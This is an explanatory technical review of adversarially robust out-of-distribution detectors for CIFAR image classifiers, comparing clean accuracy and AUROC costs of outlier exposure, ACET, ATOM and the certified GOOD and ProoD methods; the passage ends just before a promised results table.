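# Clean accuracy and clean detection costs of adversarially robust out-of-distribution detectors

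## How these detectors are trained and how a cost is measured

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs to an image classifier that are unlike the images from which the classifier learned its classes. Without a detector, a classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle assigns one of those ten classes even to a picture of a handwritten digit, and deep networks often do so with high confidence. With a detector, the system can reject the digit and pass it to a person or fall back on a safe default. Images from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID) images, and all others are called OOD images or outliers.

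Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make a detector accept an outlier it would otherwise reject, and the classifiers that detectors protect have the same weakness. Researchers have therefore trained detectors to withstand such changes, but these robust detectors often do worse than ordinary ones on unaltered images. It is harder to establish how much of this loss comes from robustness itself, because robust and ordinary detectors often also differ in network size, training data and testing method.

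### Detection scores

A classifier $f$ with $K$ classes turns an image $x$ into $K$ probabilities, $f_1(x)$ to $f_K(x)$, which sum to one. The network's last step, softmax, produces these probabilities from its raw outputs. The detector gives the image a single numerical score and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest of the $K$ values. With ten classes this score cannot fall below 0.1, and a value close to 0.1 suggests an outlier.

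Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of the largest one:

$$H(f(x)) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} f_c(x)\,\log f_c(x)$$

The entropy of the classifier's output is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches $\log K$ when the $K$ known classes share it equally, so high entropy suggests an outlier. Some detectors use a separate discriminator, a second network trained only to tell ID images from outliers, instead of the spread of probability over the known classes. Others add a class to the classifier, number $K+1$, that is reserved for outliers, and use its probability as the score.

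### The image sets

Six public image sets recur in this research. CIFAR-10, which usually serves as the ID set, contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10. SVHN contains small colour images of house numbers, with the ten digits as classes. Textures contains photographs of textured surfaces. Places365 contains about 1.8 million photographs of scenes in 365 categories. TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of the much larger ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

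The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) separates near from far outliers by how close an unseen class is to a known one. When the known classes are those of CIFAR-10, house numbers are far outliers. CIFAR-100 contains near outliers such as pickup trucks, which are close to CIFAR-10's automobile and truck classes.

### AUROC and FPR95

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random ID image as more ID-like than a random outlier. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

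AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one ID image and one outlier in which the ID image has the higher score, where higher means more ID-like. Suppose that three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three outliers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The ID image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except the ID image at 0.6 and the outlier at 0.7, so the clean AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. If an attacker alters the outliers so that each gains 0.15, they score 0.85, 0.45 and 0.35. The outlier at 0.85 now outscores the ID images at 0.8 and 0.6, so the attacked AUROC is 7/9, or 78%.

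AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a working system uses one. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Some papers swap the roles. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

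In either version, a small drop in AUROC can hide a large rise in FPR95. For example, suppose a detector scores 96 of 100 ID images above all 100 outliers, and the other four below the same 40 outliers. Only 160 of the 10,000 ID-outlier pairs are out of order, so AUROC is 98.4%, and the threshold that accepts 95 ID images accepts no outliers. If two more ID images score as low as those four, AUROC falls only to 97.6%. But the threshold must now be low enough to accept one of the six low-scoring ID images, so it also accepts the 40 outliers that score above them, and FPR95 rises from 0% to 40%.

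Real detectors behave similarly, though less sharply. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trained robust and non-robust networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on Places365. Its own robust method had a clean AUROC 3.5 points lower than its non-robust baseline (89.65% versus 93.18%) and an FPR95 14 points higher (41.99% versus 28.07%).

### Outlier exposure

A classifier trained only on ID images has had no reason to give low confidence to anything else. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, supplies one by adding a second set of images to the training, with a penalty for confident answers on them:

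$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct class $y$ gets a high probability. In the second term, $x'$ is a training outlier, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$, and $H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))$ is the cross-entropy $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log f_c(x')$. This cross-entropy is smallest when the output is uniform. With ten classes, it is $\log 10$, about 2.30, for a uniform output and about 4.15 for an output with 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the rest. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

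For image tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues used a weight of 0.5, chosen so that the effect on classification accuracy was negligible. Their training outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, with the CIFAR images removed. Detection also improved on test outliers from other datasets. With maximum softmax probability as the score, average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. Because outlier exposure improves detection on clean images with so little effect on accuracy, it is the natural baseline for a robust detector.

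Outlier exposure alone gives almost no protection against an attacker. The non-robust baseline of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, trained with outlier exposure, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with a clean AUROC of 99.68%. Attacking only the SVHN images reduced this to 0.00%, meaning that practically every SVHN image scored as more in-distribution than every CIFAR-10 image.

### Adversarial training

The standard remedy is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

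$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the change to the image. The condition under the maximum limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\epsilon$, the attack radius. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in an ordinary image file. Another is 0.01, about a third as large. The inner maximisation plays the attacker's role by finding the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation plays the defender's by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

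Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts at a random point within the radius. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects the result back by clipping any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. After several rounds, the altered image replaces the original in an ordinary training step. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they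 argued that an attacker using gradients is unlikely to do much better.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from the beginning. In the original experiments, a wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%. Small networks trained against PGD in the same experiments sometimes gave the same class for every image, although they were accurate after ordinary training.

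Robust detectors combine this scheme with outlier exposure. They put the maximisation inside the outlier term, so the network learns to give near-uniform outputs even for outliers altered to raise its confidence. Some methods also put a maximisation inside the classification term, which reflects a disagreement over what an attacker can be expected to do.

### Outlier-only and two-sided attacks

An outlier-only attack alters only OOD images, to make the detector accept them as ID. A two-sided attack also alters ID images to make the detector reject them.

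Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) give two arguments for the narrower version in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. First, an outlier is by definition far in meaning from the ID classes, so no invisible change should make it acceptable. The status of a slightly altered ID image is less clear. It may still count as ID if the change looks like camera noise, but a detector arguably ought to reject it if the change is highly atypical. Second, robustness on ID images is known to lower clean accuracy, and they wanted a method that leaves performance on ID images intact.

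Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, take the opposite view. They argue that an image keeps its meaning even under a perturbation of 8/255, so the detector's decision should stay the same for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a practical example that also supports this view, in which a self-driving car slows down or changes its route because someone has made an ordinary road scene look anomalous to its detector. The choice depends on the threat. A system whose only serious failure is to accept an outlier needs less robustness than one that an attacker could also disable with false alarms.

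The two-sided attack is harder to resist because, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues put it, the attacker's budget has effectively doubled. When only the outliers gain 0.15, an ID image still scores higher than an outlier if it led by more than 0.15. When the ID images also lose 0.15, it must have led by more than 0.30. In the earlier six-score example, the ID scores become 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45, and the outlier scores become 0.85, 0.45 and 0.35. The ID image now scores higher in five of the nine pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC falls from 78% under the one-sided attack to 61%.

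Training a detector to resist attacks on ID points does not make it resist attacks on outliers, or vice versa. Lyons Keenan and colleagues showed this with points in a plane, using two square regions for ID classes and two for outliers, far enough apart that a perfectly robust solution existed. A network trained only with attacks on ID points resisted those attacks but still accepted altered outliers, while one trained only with attacks on outliers resisted those but not attacks on ID points. Only the network trained with both kinds of attack resisted both.

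### Measuring a clean cost

On unaltered images, robust training may lower both clean accuracy, which is the share of ID test images classified correctly, and clean AUROC. It may also make the detector miss more near outliers. An average over several outlier sets can hide this last loss if house numbers remain easy to tell from CIFAR-10 images but pickup trucks do not.

A clean cost is the loss in clean accuracy or clean AUROC relative to a non-robust network with the same architecture, training outliers and training schedule. Matching these conditions rules out other causes of the loss. Larger networks tend to be more accurate whether or not training includes attacks, so comparing a small robust network with a large ordinary one would include the effect of size in the measured cost. The schedule matters because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, outlier exposure from the start of training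 can work better than adding it to an already trained network.

A robust detector trained on outliers must be compared with a baseline that was also trained on outliers. For example, a hypothetical robust CIFAR-10 detector trained this way, with a clean AUROC of 93%, would appear to gain 3.7 points over the 89.3% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured without outlier exposure, but it would be 4.8 points below the 97.8% they measured with it. Both detectors should also use the same detection score, because changing the score alone can change the AUROC. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured a clean AUROC of 73.5% with maximum softmax probability and 83.6% with a score based on distances between the network's internal features.

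A low clean cost may only mean that the network gained little robustness, so researchers also have to test the detector with a strong attack aimed at the detection score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested an earlier defence called OSAD, whose developers had attacked only its classifier. Its detection AUROC was 81.3% when the classifier was attacked and 54.4%, close to chance, when the detector was attacked. The attack also needs enough steps for the result to stabilise, about 40 in the tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. They added attacks that do not use the network's own gradients, because those gradients can mislead PGD even when the network is not robust. A detector that withstands one attack can still fail against another, and Meinke and colleagues broke two published defences with better adapted attacks. Certified detectors avoid this problem with a guaranteed AUROC, a proven lower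 bound that holds for every attack within the radius.

Scores under attack are comparable only when the radius and the type of attack match. One robust network from Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored 82.33% on SVHN under an outlier-only attack and 61.92% under a two-sided attack, both at 8/255. The radius makes as much difference. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, one earlier defence had been tested at only 1/255. When they tested it and others under a two-sided attack at 8/255, almost all did worse than chance.

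## ACET and ATOM: attacking only the outliers

ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training, 2018) and ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining, 2020) attack only the outliers during training. Their developers reported high AUROCs under attack, with little or no loss of performance on clean inputs. In later tests with stronger attacks, ATOM lost most of its robustness and ACET lost some. Most of the networks that stayed robust had lost accuracy.

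### ACET

ACET was originally designed to reduce overconfidence. Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives such a network's confidence in some class towards 100%. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. But an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was also overconfident on noise images within the normal pixel range, with an average maximum softmax probability of 82.5%.

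Their simpler remedy, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), adds noise images to the training set and penalises confidence on them, much as outlier exposure does with photographs. ACET also attacks the noise images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log f_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{c}\,\log f_c(u)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on $N$ training images. In the second, $z$ is a noise image, $u$ is an altered version of it, and the maximum over $c$ picks out the highest class probability. That probability is lowest when the output is uniform, so minimising the second term pushes the network towards a uniform output at the worst point the attack can find near each noise image.

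Half of every training batch was noise. To make a noise image, Hein and colleagues shuffled the pixels of a training image or drew pixel values at random, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast. PGD then altered each noise image in 40 steps of 0.0075 within a radius of 0.3, and the network trained on the altered version. This radius is nearly ten times 8/255, but noise changed this much still looks nothing like a CIFAR-10 image.

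On CIFAR-10, ACET did not reduce clean accuracy or clean AUROC relative to CEDA, its matched baseline, which trains on the same noise without attacks. Clean accuracy was 91.56% for ACET and 91.13% for CEDA. Clean AUROC against SVHN was 98.1% for ACET and 97.8% for CEDA, and against CIFAR-100 it was 85.2% for ACET and 85.0% for CEDA. Under a 200-step attack on noise images, ACET kept an AUROC of 99.9%, while CEDA's fell to 3.2%.

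Hein and colleagues attacked only noise outliers, so their results don't show whether ACET could resist altered photographs. They also chose noise that would almost never resemble a real image, so that low confidence around it would not interfere with classification. Photographs of real objects lie much closer to the ID classes, so low confidence around them is more likely to interfere.

### ATOM

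Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, trained on attacked photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their detection score is the probability of an additional outlier class, $K+1$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{mined}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}-\log f_{K+1}(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

The second term is small only if the network still assigns an outlier to class $K+1$ after the attack. $D_{\text{mined}}$ is a selection of outliers that the method renews before every pass through the training data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each pass runs as follows:

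1. Draw 400,000 outliers at random from the large collection.
2. Compute the current network's probability of class $K+1$ for each one, and sort them from lowest to highest. Those at the top of the list look most like ID images to the network.
3. Skip a fraction $q$ of the 400,000 from the top of the list and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train for one pass on batches of 64 ID images and 128 of the selected outliers. Attack half of the outliers with five PGD steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, and leave the other half unaltered.

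When Chen and colleagues trained on random outliers instead of selected ones, the network soon gave most of them a probability near 1 for class $K+1$, and such easy examples no longer improved the boundary between ID images and outliers. The method skips the first fraction $q$ of the sorted list because, even after duplicates were removed, the web images still included some from the CIFAR classes, and these tend to come first. Validation on held-out web images gave $q=0.125$ for CIFAR-10, which skips 50,000 images, and $q=0.5$ for CIFAR-100, which skips 200,000.

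For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained a version of ACET on the web images instead of noise, with the same 8/255 radius and five PGD steps. Later comparisons use this version. The table gives their results for a DenseNet, a type of network in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier ones. The AUROCs are averages over six outlier sets, and the attack used 40 PGD steps within 8/255.

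| ID set | Method | Accuracy (%) | Clean AUROC (%) | Attacked AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.79 | 98.82 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 91.48 | 97.67 | 78.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 95.20 | 99.20 | 88.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 75.28 | 88.05 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 74.43 | 89.29 | 59.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 75.06 | 93.06 | 88.03 |

On these figures, ATOM barely reduces clean performance. Its clean AUROC is higher than that of outlier exposure, though that gain comes from the selection of outliers. When Chen and colleagues kept the selection but left the attacks out of training, clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 99.28%. Adding the attacks lowered it by only 0.08 points and raised AUROC under attack from 1.22% to 88.94%. Training with attacks on randomly chosen outliers gave an AUROC under attack of 68.64%.

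ACET lost 3.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points of average clean AUROC. Most of the AUROC loss disappeared with a different architecture, a WideResNet, where ACET's clean AUROC was 98.74% and outlier exposure's was 98.83%.

The six outlier sets were SVHN, Textures and four sets of scenes. None was CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so the averages don't directly measure performance on near outliers. When Chen and colleagues increased the attack to 100 steps with five random restarts, ATOM's attacked AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.94% to 83.78%, an early sign that the original attack was too weak.

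### The re-evaluation

Meinke and colleagues broke two published defences, ACET and ATOM, with better adapted attacks. They attacked the networks that Chen and colleagues had already trained, and also retrained both methods under new conditions.

The retraining used each method's original code with a ResNet-18 network and an attack radius of 0.01. The training outliers were downscaled photographs from OpenImages, chosen over 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators had withdrawn because of offensive labels. The outlier-exposure baseline had the same architecture and outliers, so the comparison comes close to measuring how ACET and ATOM's adversarial training affects clean performance. The match may not be exact, since the baseline did not use the ACET or ATOM code.

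Training against attacked outliers makes a network's output almost flat around them, which can make gradient-based attacks fail. If the gradient is exactly zero, a PGD step leaves the image unchanged, and the detector counts as robust on that outlier even if a small change to the image would fool it.

Something like this probably happened in the original tests. For ATOM trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, Chen and colleagues reported the same AUROC (93.68%) and FPR95 (37.78%) with and without an attack.

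Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several attacks, all aimed directly at the detection score, and kept the most damaging result for each outlier:

- APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 500 steps and five random restarts.
- A 200-step PGD with momentum, which halves its step whenever a move fails to raise the score. It started from seven points around each outlier, including a version with reduced contrast, in the hope that at least one would have a usable gradient.
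- Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network per image.

Some evidence suggests that this combination is strong. On ProoD, a certified detector, it lowered the AUROC to within 1.4 points of the proven lower bound. ACET and ATOM have no such bound, so their true worst-case AUROCs could be lower than measured.

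The next table gives the retrained networks' clean AUROC before the slash and attacked AUROC after it. The near outliers are CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 networks and CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-100 networks. The classroom images are one category of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

| ID set | Method | Accuracy (%) | Near outliers (%) | SVHN (%) | Classrooms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
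| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.91 | 91.1 / 0.9 | 97.3 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 93.63 | 78.3 / 21.7 | 94.4 / 24.1 | 79.8 / 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 93.43 | 86.0 / 4.0 | 99.3 / 4.6 | 89.2 / 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 77.25 | 77.4 / 0.2 | 92.3 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 68.32 | 78.3 / 50.3 | 91.1 / 67.0 | 95.9 / 75.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 73.02 | 73.0 / 1.4 | 97.8 / 0.7 | 75.8 / 2.6 |

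On CIFAR-10, ATOM and ACET lose little accuracy, 1.3 and 1.5 points respectively. Their losses in clean AUROC against CIFAR-100 are much larger, at 12.8 points for ATOM and 5.1 for ACET. Both have a lower clean AUROC on this task than an ordinary network trained without outliers, which reached 90.0%. They gained little robustness, since every attacked AUROC in these two rows is far below the 50% of random guessing.

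Robustness alone is unlikely to explain these clean losses, because the same networks also performed poorly on unaltered images similar to those they were trained on. On held-out OpenImages photographs, clean AUROC was 73.4% for ATOM and 81.7% for ACET, compared with 99.7% for outlier exposure. These low scores suggest that training partly failed for ATOM and ACET.

One possible reason in ATOM's case is the skipped fraction $q$, whose best value depends on the outlier collection. When Chen and colleagues replaced the web images with ImageNet crops, the best value for CIFAR-10 fell from 0.125 to 0. If the retraining kept a value tuned for the web images, part of ATOM's loss comes from that choice.

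The CIFAR-100 version of ATOM is the only retrained network in the table with substantial robustness, and it lost 8.9 points of accuracy. Its clean AUROC held up fairly well, rising 0.9 points on near outliers and falling 4.1 on classrooms. But its robustness did not extend beyond the radius used in training. When Meinke and colleagues tested the same network at 8/255, its attacked AUROC against SVHN fell from 67.0% to 15.2%. Even at 0.01, it would be of little use with a practical threshold, because its FPR95 on attacked SVHN images was 97.4%.

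Results also varied widely between outlier sets. The CIFAR-10 version of ATOM had an attacked AUROC of 98.4% on LSUN photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, but only 12.1% on small crops from LSUN. Testing on the shrunken photographs alone would have made the method look almost perfectly robust.

### The original networks under the stronger attack

The networks that Chen and colleagues trained are a fairer test of the original claims, because they keep the original architecture, outliers and settings. They were trained to resist attacks at 8/255 (about 0.03), and Meinke and colleagues attacked them at 0.01, which should have been easier to withstand. Meinke and colleagues' outlier-exposure networks in this table also trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, but they are ResNet-18s instead of DenseNets.

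| ID set | Method | Accuracy (%) | Near outliers, clean / attacked (%) | SVHN, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 95.53 | 96.1 / 6.0 | 99.2 / 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 95.20 | 93.7 / 14.4 | 99.6 / 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 91.48 | 91.2 / 80.5 | 95.3 / 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 77.28 | 83.9 / 0.8 | 92.8 / 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 75.06 | 64.3 / 0.2 | 93.6 / 0.2 |
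| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 74.43 | 79.8 / 0.2 | 90.2 / 0.0 |

ATOM is much less robust than reported. For the CIFAR-100 network on SVHN, Chen and colleagues reported an attacked AUROC of 93.68% at a radius of 8/255, but the stronger attack reduced it to 0.2% at 0.01. The reported figure must be wrong, because every change allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 8/255, so a network cannot be more robust at the larger radius. The 86.86% they reported for ACET on the same pair of image sets was also wrong, and the new figure was 0.0%.

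The CIFAR-10 version of ACET is the exception, with attacked AUROCs of 80.5% on near outliers, 87.6% on SVHN and 95.0% on classrooms. These figures show real robustness at a radius of 0.01, but they do not confirm the 78% average that Chen and colleagues reported at 8/255, because attacks with a smaller radius are easier to withstand.

The table also shows a weakness in ATOM's clean detection on CIFAR-10 images, which the original tests did not include. ATOM's CIFAR-100 network had a clean AUROC of only 64.3% on these images, compared with 79.8% for ACET with the same architecture and outlier collection. On SVHN, which was among the original test sets, ATOM was ahead by 3.4 points.

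### Clean cost as a sign of robustness

Of the two original CIFAR-10 networks, ATOM appeared to lose no accuracy but had almost no robustness. It classified 95.20% of images correctly, but its AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell to 14.4% under attack. ACET had an attacked AUROC of 80.5% but classified only 91.48% of images correctly. Its accuracy was 4.1 points below that of outlier exposure in the re-evaluation, and 3.3 points below that of a closer match, the DenseNet that Chen and colleagues trained with outlier exposure.

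A weak attack can thus make a network look robust with no loss of clean performance. If the attack used in training rarely finds a harmful change, the attacked outliers have nearly the same effect as unaltered ones, and the network ends up close to one trained with ordinary outlier exposure, with similar accuracy. If the test attack has the same weakness, the network will appear robust.

Conversely, a loss of clean performance does not reliably indicate robustness. The retrained CIFAR-100 version of ACET lost 4.2 points of accuracy and 4.4 points of clean AUROC on near outliers, yet its AUROC on them under attack was 1.4%. The original CIFAR-100 version lost 0.9 points of accuracy relative to the DenseNet baseline and was no more robust. The retrained CIFAR-10 version of ATOM is a milder case. It lost 12.8 points of clean AUROC on near outliers, and its AUROC under attack was 21.7%.

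Such losses cannot be attributed to robustness, because the networks gained hardly any. Only two networks lost accuracy while gaining substantial robustness. The original ACET lost 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, and the retrained ATOM lost 8.9 points on CIFAR-100. They differ in method, architecture, training outliers, radius and number of classes, so the difference between their losses cannot be attributed to any one of these.

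Chance may also have affected both figures. Meinke and colleagues found that training with either method gave inconsistent results and sometimes produced almost no robustness. Across five training runs of their outlier-exposure baseline, clean AUROC against CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but they gave no such figure for ACET or ATOM. Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of ATOM's 8.9-point loss would recur in another successful run, or whether ACET's failure on CIFAR-100 is typical.

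## GOOD and ProoD: certified detectors

A stronger attack removed most of ATOM's reported robustness, and a still stronger one might lower the remaining scores further. A certified detector avoids this uncertainty by providing a computed upper limit on each outlier's score that holds under any change within the attack radius. GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection, 2020) trains the whole classifier to keep these limits low, which lowers both its accuracy and its clean AUROC. ProoD (provable out-of-distribution detector, 2021) does not constrain the classifier this way and instead certifies a small second network. It loses almost no clean performance, but its guarantees are weak.

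### Interval bound propagation

Both methods compute their limits with interval bound propagation (IBP). *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) made IBP a practical way to train classifiers. IBP sends a range for each pixel through the network, from $\epsilon$ below the pixel's value to $\epsilon$ above it, instead of the single value used in an ordinary pass. For every unit in the network, it computes a range that contains all the values the unit could take.

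Each range has a midpoint $m$ and a half-width $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns them into

$$m' = Wm + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are needed because a negative weight flips a range but does not narrow it, so half-widths can only add up. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of the range with zero. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes.

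For example, suppose two pixels have values 0.6 and 0.4 and the radius is 0.1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference. The sum has midpoint 1.0 and half-width 0.2, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference has midpoint 0.2 and the same half-width, so it lies between 0.0 and 0.4. Neither range contains negative values, so the ReLU units change nothing. A second layer adds the two results, and IBP gives a range from 0.8 to 1.6.

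This range is twice as wide as it should be. The sum plus the difference equals twice the first pixel, so the true range is 1.0 to 1.4. The sum is largest when the second pixel is 0.5, and the difference is largest when that pixel is 0.3. IBP does not track that both depend on the second pixel, so it allows both maxima at once.

The error compounds with depth. Suppose every layer takes the sum and difference of the two values before it, with biases that keep all values positive. The computed ranges are twice as wide as the true ranges after two layers, four times as wide after four and eight times as wide after six. Real networks are less regular, but their bounds also loosen as layers are added. Widening the layers does less harm. In experiments in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), making a convolutional network up to 16 times wider loosened the bounds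 only gradually, and certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, though by less with each increase in width.

Training on the bounds makes them much tighter, because it finds weights for which IBP is nearly exact. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way at a radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues used IBP to prove that no attack within that radius could raise the error rate above 68.44%. A more precise but far slower method lowered this limit only to 67.96%.

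The restriction on the weights can greatly reduce accuracy when the certificate covers ID images. Gowal and colleagues trained one architecture three ways on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, at 64 by 64 pixels and a radius of 1/255. Clean accuracy was 51.2% after ordinary training, 48.5% after adversarial training and 16.0% after IBP training. GOOD and ProoD apply the bounds only to outliers, so they still use an ordinary classification loss on ID images.

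### Guaranteed AUROC

The guaranteed AUROC compares the actual scores of ID images with the computed limits for outliers:

$$\text{guaranteed AUROC}=P\big(h(x)>\overline{h}(x')\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the score of a random ID image and $\overline{h}(x')$ is the upper limit on the score of a random outlier under any change within the radius. In the earlier six-score example, the ID images scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and an attack raised the outliers to 0.85, 0.45 and 0.35, for an attacked AUROC of 78%. Suppose IBP gives upper limits of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.50 for these outliers. The ID score exceeds the outlier's limit in five of the nine pairs, so the guaranteed AUROC is 56%. The AUROC under the best possible attack must lie between 56% and 78%.

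A guaranteed AUROC of 0% may mean only that nobody can compute a useful limit for the network. For example, ACET's guaranteed AUROC is always 0%, even for the CIFAR-10 network that withstood the strong attacks.

A detector can have a guaranteed AUROC of 50% without having learned anything. If it gives every image the same score, its clean AUROC is 50%, because ties count as half, and no attack can change its scores.

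### GOOD: certifying the whole classifier

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduces GOOD, which follows the same plan as ACET but replaces the PGD attack in the worst-case term for outliers with an IBP limit that no attack can exceed.

The detection score is the maximum softmax probability. Let $s_k(x)$ be the network's raw output for class $k$, before softmax. The probability of a class depends only on the differences between raw outputs, and IBP gives an upper limit $\overline{d}_{kl}$ on each difference $s_k-s_l$. The confidence near an outlier $x'$ therefore satisfies

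$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_k f_k(x'+\delta)\;\le\;\max_k\;\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-\overline{d}_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no raw output can exceed another by more than 1, confidence cannot exceed 23%. If the difference can reach 5, the limit is 94%. The number of pairwise differences between outputs grows with the square of the number of classes, from 100 for CIFAR-10 to 10,000 for CIFAR-100.

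Early in training these limits can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore penalised a logarithm of the largest one:

$$L_\epsilon(x')=\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_{k,l}\overline{d}_{kl}\big)^2+1\Big)$$

A limit of 100 then adds only about 8.5 to the loss. Even so, when they added the full term at once, the network collapsed to a uniform output for every image and did not recover. For CIFAR-10, they started from a network trained with CEDA. They raised the radius to 0.01 over about 200 passes through the training data, raised the weight of the outlier term over about 300, and trained for 900 in total. The network had eight layers, far fewer than a modern classifier, because the bounds would have been too loose in a deeper one.

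Some training outliers look so much like ID images that the network can't be unconfident around them without also being unconfident on ID images. GOOD can exempt these outliers from the worst-case loss. It sorts the outliers in each batch by their worst-case loss, applies that loss to those with the lowest values, and gives the rest the same loss with a radius of zero. The number in a network's name is the percentage of outliers that get the worst-case loss. GOOD80 exempts the 20% with the highest values, which are the kind of outlier that ATOM's mining mostly selects.

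GOOD0 uses no worst-case bounds, so it is a matched baseline. The table shows the original CIFAR-10 results, which used 80 Million Tiny Images as training outliers, CIFAR-100 as test outliers and a radius of 0.01.

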